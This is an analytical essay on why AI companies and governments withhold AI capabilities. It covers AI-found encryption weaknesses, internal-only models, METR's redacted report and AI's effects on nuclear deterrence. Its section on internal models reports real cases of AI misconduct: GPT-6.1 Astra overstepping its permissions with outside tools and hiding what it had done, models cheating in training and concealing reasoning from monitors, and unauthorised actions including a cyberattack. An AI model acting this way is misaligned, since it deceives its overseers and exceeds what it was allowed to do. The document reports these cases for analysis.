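The companies and the NSA have withheld the details from the public, most foreign governments and most cryptographers. Cloudflare had at least a partial briefing, and Britain knows enough to call the discovery valid. Few other governments are likely to have the finding unless they have discovered it themselves.

Suppose that the United States and a rival have recorded each other's encrypted messages since 2018, and that both encrypted them using a weak elliptic curve. If the companies published a practical attack on the curve, each government could decrypt the messages it had recorded. If only the United States had the attack, it could read the rival's old messages while its own stayed protected. The rival also wouldn't know which of its secrets were exposed, so it might keep using compromised plans or informants. If the rival changed its encryption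 in 2027, only messages sent after the change would be protected.

So secrecy can protect ordinary users from criminals and hostile states while also giving American intelligence an advantage. Nobody has shown that the NSA is using the discoveries this way, and doing so may not yet be possible, but the agency would have little reason to reveal such use.

The NSA's public warning suggests that the agency was concerned about more than spying, because foreign governments can follow the same advice and the NSA would then be unable to read their future messages. But it may have had little choice, because the companies already knew about the weaknesses and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

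Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency had exploited a weakness in elliptic curves for years and disclosed it only when AI could find it too. The main evidence is that the NSA stopped approving P-256 in 2015, but it could have done so to require a larger safety margin. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new also counts against the theory, although Whitehouse might not know everything the NSA knows. Wang's reasoning about incentives is still sound, because a secret weakness becomes less useful to a spy agency, and more dangerous to its own country, as more people become able to find it.

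### Rules made for software flaws

Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a software flaw normally give the maker 90 days before publishing it. A maker has less reason to fix a flaw quickly if it expects the flaw never to be published. Publication also lets other people check the fix and look for similar flaws.

Because no single maker can fix a weak encryption method, thousands of organisations have to replace it in browsers, servers, payment terminals and satellites, and some equipment cannot be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, federal agencies have until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. A full description on 2 March 2027, ninety days after the American announcement, would expose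 many users who had done nothing wrong.

But the companies have not announced a deadline. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that Prince said researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public, which implies that they will eventually be published. The joint statement contains no such promise. The companies could have set a distant date, or named the weak methods now and kept the attack secret, which would have given users clearer instructions. Naming the methods would also have told attackers where to look, though this matters less after Valsorda's post.

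The US government uses a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to reveal flaws it knows about. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments weigh a flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to the product's users. They consider, among other things, how many people use the product and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. They can tell the maker, or keep the flaw secret and reconsider later. The NSA acts as the secretariat, and Soghoian argues that the process is tilted towards secrecy.

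It is unclear whether officials applied this process to the AI companies' discoveries. If they did, two of its criteria strongly favoured disclosure. Internet encryption has billions of users, and two companies had separately found weaknesses in it within months, which suggests that others could too. The argument against disclosure was that an attacker could exploit a published method long before everyone had replaced the encryption. The agencies told everybody to replace it without explaining exactly what was wrong.

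### HAWK

In July, Anthropic had been willing to publish an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering as protection against quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers found the attack using Claude Mythos Preview.

The attack used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. It halved the effective key strength, according to CyberScoop, so users would have needed keys twice as large to get the same protection. Strength is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Anthropic said that doubling the key size would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

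Publishing did little harm because no working system relied on HAWK yet, so the attack exposed no messages. NIST also learned of the weakness while it could still easily reject HAWK. Secrecy would have helped only a government that hoped to exploit HAWK once it was in use.

Anthropic published an attack on a method that nobody used and another attack that nobody could carry out, but withheld a discovery that might endanger people now. One would expect this from a company worried about harm. A desire for publicity explains it less well, since breaking the internet's main encryption would have attracted far more attention than breaking HAWK. But withholding the discovery also protected Anthropic's own systems, which it was still moving to new encryption. The company gave up little obvious revenue, since it could not easily sell a method of attacking other people's messages. It also gave up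 scientific credit, but recovered some of it through the joint statement.

### The pause in research

A company that keeps a code-breaking discovery secret can still look for others, but by December the leading American companies had reportedly stopped looking. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff not to use the company's AI on mathematics that might break encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

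Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused work on AI-powered cryptography at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. The NSA was considering further rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and let the agency see any important result first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be legally binding.

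On 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but helping companies protect their work from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This general denial doesn't rule out a temporary pause in one field.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies handle such work and "who sees what when". The companies also have a business reason to cooperate, because the administration can delay or block their models. Yet their joint statement defended testing the models on encryption. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies were apparently complying with a pause whose reasoning they did not fully accept, so the pause is poor evidence of voluntary restraint.

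The pause makes most sense if the main danger is theft, since nobody can steal a result that hasn't been found, and less sense if the Chinese laboratory can find the result without help. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If so, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of the time American researchers had to find further weaknesses first and warn users.

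## Models that companies keep for their own use

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI gave up a product, but a developer's staff can still use an unreleased model, and if the model speeds up AI research, that use may be worth more than selling it. By one outside estimate, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. There is much less evidence that any company has kept a particular model unreleased to speed up its own research.

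### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI wanted GPT-6.1 Astra to do long tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes two failings, based on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking, and it tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both points. OpenAI judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

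Customers would object to these faults as much as safety researchers would. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared calendar doesn't want it to also email their clients and then report that it only moved two meetings. So a company that cared only about its reputation might also have cancelled the model.

Nothing about the decision suggests a concern for strategic stability. Hacking is the ability most likely to worry governments, and OpenAI had already released a model that excelled at it, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI had slowed the release in August because it could not rule out a Critical rating. It then strengthened the safeguards, limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and put the model on sale.

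The replacement effect doesn't explain the cancellation either. GPT-6.1 Astra would have taken sales from GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had planned for that and was releasing new models every few weeks. Cancelling the launch left it with an older product to sell while it was preparing to go public.

OpenAI continued to release autonomous agents. On 29 September, the day after it confirmed the cancellation, it introduced Dots, a set of "always-on agents" that run on the older GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI (2026). By early December its strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a better Astra.

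OpenAI may also have kept part of the cancelled model for its own use. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a brief summary of the Journal's report, writes that the company would use the same base model for further research. The base model, the most expensive part of the finished model, is what a developer has before the later training that shapes how the model behaves.

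### The debate over internal-only models

Developers often train models that they never sell. In August Anthropic disclosed one, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and work done by agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions it trains during normal research. That may be the whole explanation, since Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been, although it was more than an experiment if staff relied on it for daily work.

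By November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop releasing their best models altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. One option was to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and another was to stop training new ones. Some favoured a compromise in which the companies would keep the strongest models internal and offer outsiders narrower products for science, mathematics or office work.

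Anonymous employees who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article doesn't show how common these views are. But it is useful evidence that these employees fear the models themselves more than what customers might do with them. The employees described models that cheat to score well in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

Keeping such a model inside the company would not remove that danger. Fortune (2026) reports that unreleased models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing had already taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, but it may also give an internal model more freedom. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions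 trained to comply with any request, and that these may be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

Anthropic accepted this point in its reply to Mills. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for one recent model in order to improve security. The delay is better evidence of restraint than an unreleased model, because Anthropic's own researchers also went without the model during that time. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would reduce its sales, but its staff could still use the models in the meantime.

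### Why a model may be worth more inside the company

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and has a model that doubles the speed of AI research. If A keeps the model to itself for a year, it makes two years' worth of progress while B makes one, and its lead grows from six months to eighteen. If A sells the model and B uses it equally well, both make two years' worth of progress. B is still the same distance behind, but at its new speed it can cover that distance in three months, so selling the model halves A's lead in time. B might also train a copy on the model's answers. If A kept the model and hid its lead, rival governments could find that alarming.

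Limited computing power gives A another reason to keep the model. Suppose A can sell an hour on one of its chips for $5, or use the hour to do research that would otherwise cost $20 in salaries. A then gives up $15 for every hour it sells. The gain from research will shrink as A uses more hours, because it will run the most promising experiments first. When another hour of research is worth less than $5, A should sell the remaining hours.

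Some observers suspected that a shortage of chips was behind the delay to Mythos Preview. Such a shortage can explain why a company serves few customers. Fear of helping competitors better explains why a company would give those customers an inferior model, because a company short of chips could still run its best model in the computing time it sells, and charge more.

A company can also sell a strong model while withholding only the capabilities that would help rivals most. Anthropic did this when it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models. The limits probably cost it very little revenue because so few requests involve that work.

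But companies earn nothing from customers on a model they don't release, and frontier developers need a lot of money. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street they were growing fast while assuring governments their models were safe. Anthropic had just updated Fable and Mythos in response to complaints about price, data sharing and excessive refusals. If a competitor sells something better, customers can leave, and investors may too. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Fortune that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors also keep companies building models they do not know how to align reliably.

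A company may be able to keep its strongest model to itself and still make money from it, by using it to train a smaller, cheaper model to sell. Customers then get some of the improvement without competitors ever getting access to the original.

### What AI researchers expected

Researchers saw many of these incentives before the events of 2026. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. One topic was whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

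Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The paper's abstract reports a higher figure. It states that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved" for use inside companies or governments. The difference may be partly due to wording, since a company could reserve more of its models and still release others.

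| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
| Releasing it would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 |
| **For releasing it** | |
| The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | 7 |
| The company's culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
| Customers in other fields would find valuable uses for it | 4 |
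| The knowledge would leak anyway | 3 |

The reasons for keeping models for internal use were mostly commercial. Even the six interviews about copying and misuse included worries that a model would lose its value once others copied it. Yet 20 of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They evidently thought companies could restrict these models without being especially cautious.

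One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. Another, the founder of a start-up, thought secrecy was less likely than people assume because the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year". A researcher at a frontier company said that AI companies know little about most other industries and so have a lot to gain from trading with them.

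The counts are only a rough guide, and a reason that came up in 12 interviews isn't necessarily twice as important as one that came up in six. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude, an AI model, sorted the participants' positions on questions such as whether companies would release their models.

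So far, events have supported both predictions. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its hacking ability. But Anthropic kept Model 2 for its own use, and in November both companies had much stronger models than the ones they were selling.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has made the most detailed outside estimate of how much a developer gains from using AI in its own research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

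METR looked at an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, at least on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI.

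Individual employees reported larger gains. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of a fourfold average increase in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview. One likely reason for the gap is that a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

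These figures show that using AI in research is valuable, but they don't measure how much Anthropic gains by withholding models. Rivals can buy Fable 5, although it passes requests about building frontier models to a weaker model. Anthropic's advantage from withholding a model depends on how much better it is than any model rivals can buy or build.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does little to settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the report quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

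Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping rivals slow, but it has also argued publicly that the whole industry should slow down. Either motive would lead it to hide useful research methods. One way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether it will share the evidence with people who have no commercial use for it.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that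 Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

The committee doesn't build AI models, so a confidential copy would help Anthropic's rivals only if it leaked. That risk is real, and other parliaments might make the same request. But Anthropic had already trusted METR with the evidence, so the company could presumably find a secure way to show it to a few legislators or their advisers.

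The redactions matter more because Anthropic had left some of its doubts out of an earlier public statement. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

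### What companies have to disclose

Laws on frontier AI mostly apply when a company releases a model. Kwon and Casper compared the rules in force or under discussion in January 2026 and found gaps in how each covered internal use.

| Law or proposal | What it requires for internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework that covers internal use, confidential risk summaries every quarter, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Regulators get summaries without the test data and have no independent way to check them |
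| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration of large developers | Registration identifies the companies but not their internal models |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when a company puts it on the market |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and the model itself, if the government asks | Officials have to know whom to ask, and the ban on models that break the rules covers only outside release |

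The two state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before "extensively" using a frontier model internally, but neither defines the word. A model can go from a few experiments to running much of a company's research without any obvious moment when the duty begins. The EU's act can be read as covering models that a company uses itself, though nobody has tested this reading.

California's and New York's laws both require a company to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. The company doesn't have to publish one for a model it cancels before release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, even if its staff keep using it. The public may then learn about the model only if the company or an employee discloses it. California's law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger, but New York's has no such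 protection.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models perform, what staff use them for, how long the models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a person reviews. They acknowledge that some of this information would help competitors. If a company disclosed that it was moving more of its computing power to internal research, for example, rivals might do the same. They therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

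Outside access can also improve safety directly. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

Among other figures, Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what share of their internal computing goes to running internally deployed models. This figure would be particularly useful for judging motives. If a company says a model is too dangerous to release but uses it for most of its research, outsiders would have good reason to ask what precautions the company is taking and how much the model is worth to it.

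## AI that could threaten nuclear deterrence: what developers and states hold back

An AI system that located an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons could make a first strike look winnable. According to most recent technical studies, AI probably won't be able to do this soon, and Anthropic and OpenAI limit models under their safety policies mainly because of other dangers. Proposals for keeping AI from upsetting the nuclear balance depend on governments, which would struggle to check whether other governments kept their promises. A company that withheld such a capability on its own would gain little from the stability it protected.

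### How AI could weaken a second strike

A state could escape retaliation by destroying the other side's weapons before launch, by stopping the order to fire, or by shooting down whatever was launched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might help with each of these on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies discussed for finding submarines and found that the only use of AI that would improve detection is processing the sounds that passive sonar picks up.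 Sanchez expects gradual gains from it and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that navies can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect their submarines.

An attacker also has to find every submarine. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an AI system has a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For a 99% chance of locating all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of locating each one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, so a 40% chance of missing at least one would deter almost anybody.

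Mobile missiles on land look more exposed. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks that hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. Intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and AI is good at finding known shapes in large collections of images. Faster analysis also reduces the area an attacker has to cover. An hour after a satellite photographs a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour, the truck could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is about 35 square kilometres, which an attacker could cover with far fewer warheads.

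The defender's countermeasures can be inexpensive. A truck that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in, and decoy trucks force the attacker to follow and strike more vehicles. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that earlier studies had underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track because they assumed that armies would operate their launchers badly. Recent evidence from conventional warfare is mixed. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports Israel's claim to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of the force, after years of preparation that included smuggling drones into the country. That is impressive against conventional missiles, but missing two-thirds of an opponent's nuclear missiles would be a disastrous failure.

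AI might also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, which would matter most if a first strike had already destroyed many of the other side's missiles. To learn the difference, the software needs data on how both behave in flight. Much of that data comes from the other side's missile tests, and if the other side knows somebody is watching, it can make its decoys behave misleadingly.

Hacking command systems is the most uncertain route, and the closest to what AI models can already do. An attacker might use AI to break into the networks that detect attacks and carry orders, delaying retaliation long enough to find more of the defender's weapons. The American system has more than 150 parts, some of which may have undiscovered flaws. But states protect these networks heavily and build in backups, and an attacker could not rehearse on the real ones without risking discovery. Cutting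 communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

Some analysts think sceptics underestimate how much AI could speed up military research in general. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that this could change the balance by the mid-2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues at greater length that a leading state might combine better detection, more accurate missiles and stronger defences. Much depends on how fast the leader moves, because the countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe take time. Lalwani concedes that a very sudden leap in AI could change the calculation.

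States may react long before anybody knows whether AI can find their nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most human intellectual work), warns that nuclear powers could move towards hair-trigger alert if they think their weapons are becoming easier to find. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to let unreliable software speed up its nuclear decisions, while one that fears losing its weapons may accept the risk. So an AI system that could not find a rival's submarines might still be destabilising if the rival believed that it could.

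### What the safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to naming strategic stability. One threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. Anthropic's stated worry is that fast progress in these fields could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them. None of the thresholds mentions nuclear deterrence. The version that took effect in July was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026).

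In practice, the threshold covers less than its wording suggests. Anthropic says it will for now test only for the automation of AI research, because that is easier to measure and could quickly lead to the other dangers. A model that was unusually good at interpreting sonar, but no better than its predecessors at AI research, would not reach the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets new legal requirements, covers hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The nuclear danger in such lists is usually that a model might help somebody build a bomb.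 None of OpenAI's three tracked categories addresses the separate danger that a model might help one nuclear-armed state disarm another. The 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's add loss of control.

Limits on using AI for hacking give deterrence some protection, whatever their purpose. The safeguards that OpenAI added after it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra also made the model harder to use against a military network. But most such safeguards aim to stop criminals, terrorists and thieves. The customer most able to threaten another country's nuclear forces is the developer's own government, which may get access that the public does not.

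### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The American government is already a customer of AI developers. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

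On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and a few days later it added more explicit wording on surveillance. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies while the cases continued.

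Anthropic gave up real value by refusing, so the dispute is good evidence that it will accept a loss over a principle, though the principle does not seem to have been strategic stability. The company said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. It also said that the military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and it did not object to either, although those are the uses most likely to help a government find hidden missiles or break into a command network. A ban on autonomous weapons might indirectly help stability by slowing down a crisis, but Anthropic did not defend it on those grounds.

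### Deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage

If companies will not protect the nuclear balance, states might do it by threatening one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than people at nearly everything), because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. A state that tried should therefore expect others to sabotage the project before it was finished.

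The sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to put large data centres far from cities. They also suggest formal understandings against fortifying the data centres, which they compare to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers deliberately stayed vulnerable.

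The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a state trying to prevent superintelligence has to act before it exists, on incomplete evidence of a rival's progress. Suppose that one of a rival's 20 large data centres is training a destabilising model. If spies correctly identify such a site 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 10% of the others, they will on average flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones. If the state attacked every flagged site, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

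Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They imagine AI inspectors that check a data centre's code and report whether it complies without revealing secrets. Such inspectors would help a great deal but are still speculative. Until they exist, a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its best project, and hiding it makes rivals more likely to make mistakes.

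Escalation is just as hard to control. The victim of a covert attack may not know who did it or whether more is coming, and the attacker may not know whether it worked. A state might also mistake an attack on a data centre's power supply for the start of a wider war. The threat of attack could still make governments more cautious, but it would do so by adding another reason to attack early in a crisis, which strategic stability is supposed to remove.

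### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could instead reassure its rivals. They doubt that AI would provide a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way in everything and keep that position indefinitely. But a rival that expected AI to give the United States such an advantage might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would still develop powerful AI but would try to show that it would not use the technology to threaten another country's survival.

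Such a promise is hard to believe because the country making it would later have far more power, and therefore much more to gain by breaking it, and because its leaders or their intentions could change. A public pledge that the country could break with few consequences would not reassure anyone who was seriously frightened. Patell and Guest suggest adding measures that bind the government more tightly, including rules on who may use the most powerful systems and changes to war powers. Developers could help by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave.

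The promise does not have to be fully convincing, though, if the rival is unsure about the threat. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. The combined risk is 10%. If the rival would go to war over any risk above 8%, measures that halve the 40% chance would bring the combined risk down to 5% and prevent the war. But if the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the same measures would only cut the risk from 40% to 20%, which is still above the threshold for war. Restraint is therefore most likely to work while technical doubts about AI and nuclear weapons persist.

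Such restraint would be difficult to verify. Inspectors cannot check a future president's intentions the way they count missiles, and software that respects sovereignty today can be retrained. Patell and Guest consider ways to make an attack physically difficult, rather than only harmful to the attacker, but admit that the more powerful ones depend on technology that does not exist yet.

### A model of the race

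*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when two countries would choose to slow down together. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

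For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 30%. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of *c*.

| This country | Other country | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Normal pace | 66 | 51 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |

With the low cost, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With the high cost, a country will keep to the normal pace if it expects the other to do so, but will still accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. The threshold between the two cases is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 16 here. When *c* is above that threshold, cooperation is stable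 if each country can be confident that the other will cooperate.

Abraham and her co-authors also model a race with many rounds, where AGI has some chance of arriving in each round and AI brings smaller returns along the way. Suppose that *c* is 10, that each country picks one pace and keeps it, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round. Cooperation then holds if a steady pace earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the steady pace has to earn at least 6 more. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats, but this works only if they can detect the cheating.

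The model simplifies by assuming that both countries see the same risks and rewards, that AGI will certainly arrive, and that governments decide how fast companies work. Its numbers are placeholders, so we cannot use it to determine which column of the table the United States and China are in. It does show that warnings about AI's dangers are not enough to stop a race. Each government has to believe the warnings, know that the other does too, and be able to check what the other is doing.

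### Why a company would not slow down for stability alone

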